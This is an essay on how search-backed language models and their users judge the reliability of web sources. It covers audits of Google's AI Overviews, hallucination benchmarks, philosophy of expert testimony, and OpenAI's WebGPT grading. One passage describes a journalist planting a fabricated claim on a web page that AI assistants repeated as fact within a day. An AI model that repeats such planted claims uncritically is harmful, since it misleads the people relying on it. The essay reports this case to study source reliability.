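# Judging the reliability of web sources: philosophical and technical answers

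## Retrieval, hallucination and what makes a source reliable

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer or continue whatever text a user gives it. In its simplest form, it answers from patterns that training has left in its parameters (the numbers inside the model). It then sometimes produces plausible but false statements that its evidence doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents from the web or a stored collection for the model to use in its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model draws on both the retrieved documents and what it learned in training.

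Google's AI Overviews, the short written answers above its search results, work in roughly this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users. For decades, search engines returned a list of pages and readers chose among them. "Google is now writing answers, not just ranking them," Montgomery said in a summary of the research by the team's university, WashU (2026). Much of the work of deciding which sources to believe has moved from the reader to the system.

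### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks what year the Bob Marley Museum opened. The system first turns the question into a query. With open web search, which can retrieve any page a search engine returns, the model often writes the search phrases itself. With a curated corpus, a fixed collection of documents that people have vetted, a separate program commonly converts the question into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

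The next step is to rank the documents. A web search engine orders the pages in its index, while a system with a curated corpus picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, which draws on roughly 670 expert-written answers about the European Union. The software then copies the top few documents, or passages from them, into the model's input. The model reads them along with the question and writes an answer with links to the pages that should support it.

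Ranking normally measures relevance, not truth. A page with the wrong opening year for the museum matches the question as well as a page with the right one, because both use the same words. Commercial search engines also weigh other signals. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that Google ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones on health questions. But these signals rate the whole site and do not test the particular sentence that the answer will use. The written answer also does not have to follow the ranking. For the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues tried, AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's own top five results.

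### Grounding error and source error

One way an answer built on documents can go wrong is a grounding error, a claim that the cited source does not support. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives an example from tests made for the New York Times. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's system found the right tourism website but misread it, and named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

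A source error is a false claim that the answer repeats faithfully from its source. The museum question, from the same tests, comes close to this. The overview gave 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another. Einarsson and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal page and mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact within a day. The assistants reported the page correctly, so reading it more carefully would not have prevented the error.

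A little arithmetic shows how the two errors combine. Let m be the share of claims that misreport their source, and assume that all of these are false. Let s be the share of faithfully reported claims whose source is wrong. Faithful claims make up 1 − m of the total, and a fraction s of them are false, so the overall share of false claims is

m + (1 − m)s

With m = 4% and s = 6%, this gives 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 0.0976, or about 9.8%. Halving m lowers the total to 7.9%, and halving s lowers it to 6.9%. A model that never misreported anything (m = 0) would still be wrong 6% of the time.

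The values are illustrative, and the assumption about m is harsh, because a claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it. The formula also leaves out uncited claims and abstention, in which a model declines to answer because its evidence is insufficient. Still, it shows why Einarsson and colleagues write that grounding "moves the problem rather than removing it".

### How far retrieval lowers false statements

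With web search, few errors remain on short factual questions with well-documented answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, with web search, scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of such questions. About 3% of the test is in error, so this score is close to the highest achievable.

Fan and colleagues therefore built something harder. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then looks up the cited works, in full text where it can, and checks whether each reference is genuine and whether it supports the claim. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge instead marks a whole response as hallucinated if it installs, imports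 or calls something that does not exist. Two models ran both with and without search:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
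| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for one model and cut it by a little under a third for the other, though in two of the eight comparisons the rate went up. On research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its rate of content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's rate of content failures fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. So search gets rid of most invented references, but a model may still attribute to a real paper something that the paper does not contain. Part of the reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

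The size of the drop is more informative than the percentages, which are a poor guide to everyday use. The questions are hard by design, the claim-based scores count unsupported claims even if they are true, and newer models have replaced the two in the table.

Other evidence supports this less directly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists GPT-5 at 55.8% on questions it had to answer from memory and 77.7% on questions it could search for. The two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of search. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search made five models of the Qwen3 family better at detecting and correcting hallucinations. Weaker models gained more from search than strong ones, but could still do worse than the best models without it, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or noisy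 pages. Search can also miss the right page. In a test described in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave six models search tools and asked them about the news, and the weakest step was finding the relevant reports.

### Whether citations support the claims

In the broadest audit of grounding error in a deployed search product, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They split these into 98,020 single-fact claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

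An unsupported claim may still be true. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. The last two groups add up to 4.1%, which is close to the m of the worked example, although the true value could be higher or lower. If every unsupported claim were false, m would be 11%, and with s still at 6% the formula would give 16.3%. However, the auditors did not check pages on social media. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closings also caused problems because the pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

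Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent. Better sources would therefore lower s, but there is little reason to expect them to lower m.

In two other audits of the same product, links supported the answers much less often. The startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The Decoder reports that correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* adds that Oumi's checking model can make mistakes. According to Landymore, in *Analysis Finds That Google's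 AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale*, the upgraded model was wrong 28% of the time in Google's internal analysis, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. Google may well be right, but nothing shows that the two analyses used comparable questions.

Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for their checking model's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

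By contrast, health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' data, with support for 94.8% of claims. But they had only 74 health overviews, drawn from trending searches, whereas the questions in the later audit averaged 44 words and often called for clinical detail. The two studies also used different checkers. Agnoli and colleagues used a model from Oumi that accepted 54% of a sample in which human coders accepted 67%. One in nine is probably the better guide for ordinary topical searches, but answers to long medical questions deserve much more suspicion.

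Earlier audits are now mostly of historical interest. In one 2025 test of research agents (systems that search and write long reports), the cited page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that range, but is itself about the cruder failure of linking to pages that do not exist.

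### What "reliable" may mean

Each of these audits compares an answer with its sources or with an answer key. None of them measures s, the share of faithful claims whose source is wrong. Measuring s requires first settling what makes a source good. Strictly, a source's reliability is how often it is right about a given kind of question, but in ordinary speech the word also covers several other qualities. A source is accurate if its statements on the matter are true. It is competent if the people behind it have the knowledge to find out, and honest if they assert only what they believe, though an honest source can still be wrong. It is unbiased if it does not select or slant its material to favour a side. It is authoritative if an office or a profession gives it standing to pronounce on the subject. It is checkable if it gives the names, dates and references that a reader needs to trace a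 claim.

A source can easily have one of these properties without the others. An amateur who runs a website about edible mushrooms may describe every species in good faith but confuse two that look alike, so the site is honest but dangerous on those species. A party's campaign page may copy unemployment figures exactly from the statistics office but choose the months that embarrass the government. A model could safely use that page for one month's figure, but not to describe the trend.

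Satire is harder to judge. An article announcing that parliament has abolished Mondays is entirely false, but its author is not lying, because the author does not assert it and expects readers to see the joke. Readers may recognize the joke from the article's tone and the site's name, both of which can be missing from a retrieved passage.

An official page can become unreliable as it ages. A ministry's page on last year's entry rules was accurate when officials wrote it, and it still carries the ministry's authority after the rules have changed. The Icelandic collection mentioned above has this weakness. Experts wrote its articles and editors approved them, but they date from 2011 to 2013, and the only fault reviewers flagged was that some were out of date.

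In the health data, too, overviews that were easier to check were not more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues scored the cited pages on markers of transparency, such as named authors, references, dates and disclosed interests. Overviews that cited more transparent pages did very slightly worse against physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relation). Overviews scored no differently whether or not the cited pages supported their statements, and those without citations did about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer largely from its training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching links. In either case, readers could check a claim against the cited page, but the claim would not have come from that page.

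An instruction to use reliable sources is therefore incomplete, because somebody still has to choose which of these properties count and what to do when they conflict. When OpenAI presented its web-searching model WebGPT in 2021, it acknowledged that what makes a source reliable is a difficult judgment call, and it gave the people who graded the model's answers written instructions on how to judge whether a source deserves trust. An epistemic standard is a rule for deciding when evidence or a source is good enough to believe or cite. Einarsson and colleagues observe that people disagree about whether AI companies should write such rules, since scrutiny of sources can become editorial control.

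## How can a non-expert choose between experts who disagree?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Alvin Goldman gave the question its standard modern form in *Experts* (2001). He asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one person over another when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to judge the two by, and cannot become an expert before having to decide.

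Someone who finds opposite advice on two medical websites faces this problem, and a program that must write one answer from both faces roughly the same one. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people do, and the skill to use them to answer new questions. A novice can often see only a person's reputation, which isn't enough to make that person an expert.

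### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that might help a novice choose: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that using any of these requires the novice to trust some further source.

Experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. He suggests looking at how the experts argue instead. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that speed and polish can come from coaching. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. The novice needs help from someone who knows the subject to tell a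 sound rebuttal from a merely persuasive one.

Credentials are easier to look up. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The degree is only as reliable as their judgment, which the novice has to take on trust. In lasting disputes, both sides usually have degrees. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with the organized campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Such campaigns also set up their own institutions and award their own prizes.

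A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but it is too large to ignore. However, each side can accuse the other of bias. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, as their opponents point out. The tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, so its money did not look corrupting. Judging whether money biased the results takes knowledge of the field, or trust in someone who has it. And if a whole field shares a bias, asking more of its members won't reveal it.

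Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A novice who can't grade an expert's present answer can still grade some past ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious to everyone later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can see that the car runs again after the repair. People who keep getting such questions right, when there were thousands of possible wrong answers, must know something that others don't. The novice can then extend this trust to people these experts have trained or vouch for.

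Novices who can check an expert's track record themselves don't have to rely on anyone else's word, but few questions allow this. Levy observes that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The 2008 recession is his harder case. One estimate puts the extra suicides in Europe and North America at 10,000 or more, and another puts the extra cancer deaths in OECD countries above 250,000, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Until researchers settle how recessions affect mortality, nobody can check an economist's forecast of recession deaths. Novices also learn of most track records second-hand, so the records themselves can be disputed. People who dispute climate change, for example, say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record.

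Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend trust they already have, but cannot give them a foundation for it. People who trust the established universities pick out experts by the degrees those universities grant, while people who trust a rival institution go by its endorsements, and both groups are following Goldman's list. A novice who tries to go further is judging matters beyond their competence. This resembles what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert passes judgment on someone else's field. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

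Levy's conclusion seems right for disputes like the one over climate, where one side works to defeat every test, but it is less convincing for novices in general. He remarks that disputes tend not to last where the track record is easy to read. The disputes that last are therefore those in which the criteria have already failed, and they are a poor sample of the questions people want answered. Goldman's evidence may work quite well for choosing between two weather forecasters.

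### Counting heads

A non-expert can easily count how many other experts agree with each side, but the count can mislead if those experts didn't form their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that a visitor who hears the guru and then a thousand followers should count them all as one opinion.

His proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. Let H be the hypothesis, X the guru's believing it and Y a follower's believing it. The ratio for both beliefs together is

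[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(Y | X and H), for example, is the probability that the follower believes H, given that the guru does and that H is true. The first bracket is the ratio for the guru alone, so the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with certainty whether the guru is right or wrong. The second bracket is then 1/1, and the odds don't move. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. A follower adds evidence only by being more likely to agree with the guru's truths than with the guru's mistakes.

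Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, has an example that is easy to put numbers on. A student cheating in a logic exam looks at the answers of two classmates, Beth and Chad. Suppose that the question has two possible answers, that the cheat has no idea which is right, and that Beth is right five times in six. Her answer moves the odds from even to 5 to 1, a probability of 83.3%. What Chad's agreement adds depends on how he arrived at it:

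| How Chad got the same answer | Factor he adds | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copied Beth blindly | 1 | 83.3% |
| Copied Beth, with a check that catches half her mistakes and never spoils a right answer | 2 | 90.9% |
| Worked alone, and is also right five times in six | 5 | 96.2% |

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and says that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady reasons that the probabilities in that argument measure how reasonable it is for the novice to believe something, and that a follower's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, because they have seen whose predictions came true. In that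 case, their loyalty is a reason to believe the forecaster. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly argues that people can depend on a source entirely but not blindly. They watch for signs that it has gone wrong and compare what it tells them with what they already know, so their agreement can also be evidence.

Barnett's answer largely reconciles the two sides. He asks whether an outsider could have predicted the second opinion from the first. Suppose Chad copies Beth only if he judges her reliable, and the cheat doesn't know how he judged. Then Chad's copying is new evidence, because it shows that he judged her reliable. But if the cheat already knows that Chad approved of Beth, the copying adds nothing. Chad's approval would count just as much if he were at home ill on the day of the exam. So Coady is right that a guru's followers can supply evidence, through how they chose the guru,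 and Goldman is right that merely repeating the guru's opinion supplies none.

Experts can be dependent without copying one another. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people determine the sex of chickens by a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One woman uses a different method that is just as accurate. When she says that a bird is female and the millions say that it is male, both answers are equally likely to be right, because the millions have in effect run one test. This would be true even if each of them had discovered the method alone. Web pages that draw on the same database are in the same situation, as are pages that copy one another.

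The number of good judges who agree can also be misleading when none of them follows a guru. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which someone who observes others makes the same choice whatever their own private information suggests. Each person in a cascade may know something useful, but the number who agree doesn't reflect that knowledge. Coady uses cascades to show what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle, but still gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

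Goldman does allow that near-unanimity among scientists means something, because they have reason to criticize one another and so are probably independent enough. But a simple majority is not sufficient, because a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he says, that would give a novice no reason to side with them. Independence is also hard to judge. Levy points out that scientists properly rely on one another all the time. A biologist, for example, accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. A novice lacks the detailed knowledge of the field needed to tell healthy reliance from herding.

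### The problem of the criterion

The underlying problem is that a person needs some known truths to test sources against, but needs good sources to know those truths. Ancient sceptics used this circle, known as the problem of the criterion, as a reason to suspend judgment. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in a 1973 lecture and described two ways to break the circle.

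One approach is to start from particular truths, which Chisholm called particularism and favoured. Applied to websites, it means listing a hundred facts that nobody seriously doubts and checking which sites get them right. Goldman's track records work this way, with the eclipse as one of the facts. Sceptics will object that this assumes the knowledge in question, and Chisholm admitted that it does. A more practical worry is that people who start from different facts will approve different sites. Undisputed facts also tend to be easy, so a site that gets every European capital right may still be wrong about vaccines.

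The other way, which Chisholm called methodism, starts from a rule, such as trusting only pages with a named author and references. Anyone can apply such a rule to a page they have never seen. But the rule is arbitrary without a reason to accept it, and if the reason is that it gives good results, somebody must already have checked those results against particular truths. Sensible-looking rules can also fail. In the audit of health answers by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews that cited more transparent pages were, if anything, very slightly worse.

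A third way is to treat both the facts and the rules as open to revision and adjust each to the other. If a trusted source denies a firm belief, the reader first revises whichever has less support, the belief or the trust in the source, and continues adjusting until everything fits together. John Rawls named this state reflective equilibrium, building on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of inference. Knowledge-Based Trust, a method from Google researchers, does something similar by computer, estimating the reliability of sites from their agreement. The standard objection is that a good fit doesn't guarantee truth. Sources that repeat one another's errors also fit together, and two people who start from different beliefs can reach different conclusions.

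None of the three would satisfy a determined sceptic. Mutual adjustment is probably closest to what careful people do. It is safest when some of the facts come from outside the circle, from a measurement or something a person has seen.

### Must a source earn trust?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any assertion that a speaker or writer offers as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that a very large share of what people believe rests on it. Many people have never seen a baby born, let alone examined the circulation of the blood, so they rely on testimony for their beliefs about both.

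Reductionists hold that accepting testimony requires independent evidence that the speaker, or that kind of speaker, is usually right. The view is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and ordinary inference. It goes back to David Hume, who thought that people believe witnesses because they have learned from experience that reports generally match the facts. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children could hardly begin to learn without this trust. Modern anti-reductionists often hold that, under normal conditions, a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is a special reason to object, and has no duty to look for one.

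Critics of reductionism reply that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to support such an inference. Goldman doubts this. A small child hears an adult talk about the cat, sees the cat, and sees that the adult is looking at it. Children may therefore collect early evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know. An obvious objection to the default rule is that it invites gullibility, since speakers can lie or make mistakes. Its defenders can reply that the rule makes an exception when the listener has special reasons for doubt. Goldman describes someone relaxing in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe the descriptions until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. But the default rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other,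 because it supports believing each of them equally.

The two views differ on what a reader should do with an unknown web page. A reductionist reader has to connect the page to some record, either the site's own past claims or the performance of similar sites, and should withhold belief if there is none. This is slow and means not believing many true pages. A machine can compile such records much faster than a person, but it has less to test claims against than the child in the cat example. A language model can check some claims by calculation or by running code, but it can compare most pages only with other pages, whose reliability also has to be established.

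An anti-reductionist reader may believe the page unless something looks wrong. This default rule requires a good eye for warning signs and normal conditions. Its central cases are simple exchanges about easily known things, where there is little motive to deceive, such as asking a stranger for directions. A page that earns money from every visitor is not clearly such a case. The AI assistants that repeated a journalist's fabricated claim within a day were in effect applying the rule where conditions were not normal.

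The same question comes up when a reader treats a language model as the witness. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can pass on information reliably but lack reflective justification for it, meaning access to the reasons that make it worth believing. In Hila's view, people who cannot assess those reasons should keep assessing the reliability of the source, which is close to what a reductionist would ask. Whether the claim holds for models in general is debatable. But an answer that only restates a retrieved page is like a follower repeating a guru. It adds no evidence unless the model was more likely to pass the page on if the page was true than if it was false.

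Fallis (2004), in *On Verifying the Accuracy of Information*, applied the ideas of Hume and Goldman to library science. He asked how people can verify what they find in books, newspapers and websites, and named four things to consider: authority, independent corroboration, plausibility and support, and presentation. The first two largely correspond to Goldman's criteria of credentials and agreement, so Levy's objections apply to them too.

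The guru argument left out plausibility, which is how likely the claim was to begin with. Hume held that the more improbable an event is, the stronger the testimony needed to establish it. Suppose a source as good as Beth asserts a claim that had only a 1% chance of being true. Her testimony raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%. The same testimony would raise a claim with even odds to a probability of 83.3%. A reader or a program that weighs plausibility therefore has some protection against an unknown page, but is slow to accept surprising claims that are true.

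Presentation is probably a less useful sign of reliability than it was in 2004, since a language model can now give any page correct spelling and a measured tone. Fallis also wanted information professionals to make accuracy easier for people to verify. Levy similarly thinks it is more useful to improve the information environment, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than to give novices more advice on picking experts.

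### Echo chambers and cognitive islands

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) describes two ways a person's social surroundings can go wrong. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, perhaps because all their friends think alike. Exposure to what they have missed can burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, they may hear the other side constantly but have learned in advance to distrust it. If a leader has warned that the newspapers will attack the group with lies, each critical article confirms the warning and makes the leader look more reliable.

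Adding more sources therefore helps with a bubble but can make an echo chamber worse. Nguyen stresses that people inside an echo chamber need not be lazy or irrational. They check credentials, look for bias and note who was right before, but they rely on the wrong people to do it. Levy's point about extending trust applies to them too, except that their trust has misled them. Nguyen's remedy is for a person to set aside inherited judgments about whom to trust and start again by giving everyone the same initial credit. This is close to Reid's default, and it would be very hard for anyone to do.

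Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* deals with fields in which only experts can recognize experts. A field is a cognitive island if it offers no test that an outsider can use and has no link to another field that does. Moral judgment and the appreciation of art may well be islands, but engineering is not, because anyone can see that a bridge has fallen down. On an island, a novice has to choose advisers using the same sensibility that needs improving. Someone with poor taste in poetry picks critics who share it, learns from them, and becomes more confident in the same mistakes. Nguyen thinks this makes expert advice in such fields riskier, but not useless. Still, the evidence that Goldman valued most, a track record that a novice can verify, is missing there, so a search program that ranks poetry critics by their followers or prizes has no such record to correct its rankings.

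### How sure is sure enough?

Even a good estimate of how probable a claim is doesn't settle whether to rely on it. That also depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the gain from relying on it if it is true, and L the loss from relying on it if it is false, both compared with not relying on it at all. The expected result of relying on the claim is

pG − (1 − p)L

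which is greater than zero when

p > L / (L + G)

If the loss and the gain are equal, the bar is 1/2, so a claim only has to be more likely true than false. This is about right for a friendly quiz. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the bar is 0.95. A hiker who eats a wild mushroom gains a meal but risks liver failure, so the bar for believing it is edible should be much higher still.

In the exam example, Beth's word alone, at 83.3%, is good enough when L = G but not when L = 19G. Adding Chad's half-effective check raises the figure to 90.9%, which is still too low when L = 19G. Adding a second student who worked independently instead raises it to 96.2%, which is enough. Adding only blind copiers, even a thousand of them, would leave it at 83.3%.

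A library guide from SUNY Empire, part of the State University of New York, gives students similar advice without the algebra. The higher the stakes of what they are writing, the greater their responsibility to check their sources' accuracy themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes should affect belief or only action. Some hold that evidence alone determines what a person should believe, so the hiker may believe the mushroom is edible and still sensibly leave it alone. The distinction matters less for a system that answers questions, since it must state the claim, qualify it or abstain. But L is often unknown when the system has to answer, because the same question about two medicines may come from someone doing a crossword or from someone about to take both.

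The formula also takes p as given, so misjudging the sources can lead to the wrong decision. For example, a reader who mistakes a blind copier for an independent source will put the probability that the exam answer is correct at 96.2% instead of 83.3%, and will rely on it when the threshold is 95%.

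## WebGPT: the developer's graders decide which references to trust

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered questions fluently but often wrongly, and its answers were hard to check. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained it to search the web and quote what it found. The people who graded the answers also had to judge the sources, so OpenAI was in effect trying to train a standard of reliability into the model. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but developers still face some of the difficulties the team described.

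### How the model searched

The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received a summary of the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions and the text of the current page. It replied with a single command, such as to search Microsoft Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. In one published example, the question was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, and the model had so far quoted a birdwatching site called Outside My Window. Once the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote its answer from the question and the quotations.

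GPT-3 first learned to use the browser by copying about 6,000 demonstrations by people. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a forum on Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a contractor said which of two answers to a question was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a grader will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

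1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

### What the graders did

OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them supplied about half the data. A comparison took about ten minutes, and Nakano and colleagues divided it into seven steps:

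1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should have no answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
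7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The graders judged only whether each claim had support, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts, because the team thought this would be difficult and subjective. A false claim could pass if the grader trusted the page behind it. On many subjects the graders must have been in the position of Goldman's novice, except that OpenAI had given them written rules for choosing whom to trust.

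Graders agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. To see what this could mean, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability q. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

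q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. But if the graders share a mistake, such as trusting any site that looks professional, they can agree just as often while being right less often. The agreement rate also doesn't show how well they judged sources in particular.

Training used only the overall verdict from step 7, and the team merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, graders could skip all the other ratings 90% of the time. The team tried training the reward model to predict some of those ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. A grader's distrust of a reference therefore affected training only if it changed the overall verdict. Even then, the reward model could learn that the sources mattered only by comparing many verdicts, because a single verdict did not show whether the grader preferred an answer for its sources or for its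 clear writing.

### How well it worked

Graders preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They judged usefulness and coherence as well as accuracy, so this doesn't show that the model was more accurate than people. OpenAI itself described the two as similar in factual accuracy. A separate group of contractors, who saw the model's answers without citations, preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

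The harder test was TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. The model did better than GPT-3 without search, but worse than people.

Nakano and colleagues thought that WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions because it had an incentive to prefer reliable sources. They attributed this to the filtering that Microsoft's Bing already does and to their own instructions to the graders. They did not measure the two effects separately, so Bing's filtering may explain some of the improvement.

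The WebGPT paper also includes an example chosen to show how the model could fail. Asked "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?", GPT-3 without search declined to comment, while WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

The team's explanation was that the model had been trained on one kind of question and tested on another. ELI5 questions mostly ask how ordinary things work, whereas TruthfulQA questions are designed to trick people. This seems plausible. People who write web pages about making wishes come true are probably more often believers than sceptics, so a search using the question's own words will tend to find pages by believers. A model trained mostly on good search results has had little training in rejecting bad ones. But the team did not test this hypothesis. They suggested training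 on questions chosen to mislead the model, and paying close attention to how graders judge the sources.

Part of the trouble may have come from the questions, since WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed. In a small experiment, the team asked about ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. The affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to produce more inaccurate answers than the others, though 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion. The models still rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it.

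The graders' backgrounds may have affected the answers too. When the team asked "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times, 20 answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The team listed the contractors' viewpoints as one possible cause, along with its own viewpoints, GPT-3's original training and the search data.

### Rewarding sources that persuade

OpenAI found it difficult to judge which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support. The researchers did not expect everyone to agree with their decisions, and called for work across disciplines on criteria that are "both practical and epistemically sound". These two aims can conflict. A practical rule is one that different contractors will apply the same way within a few minutes. Trusting any government website is such a rule, but it fails when the page is out of date. Checking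 a site's track record is sounder but takes much longer.

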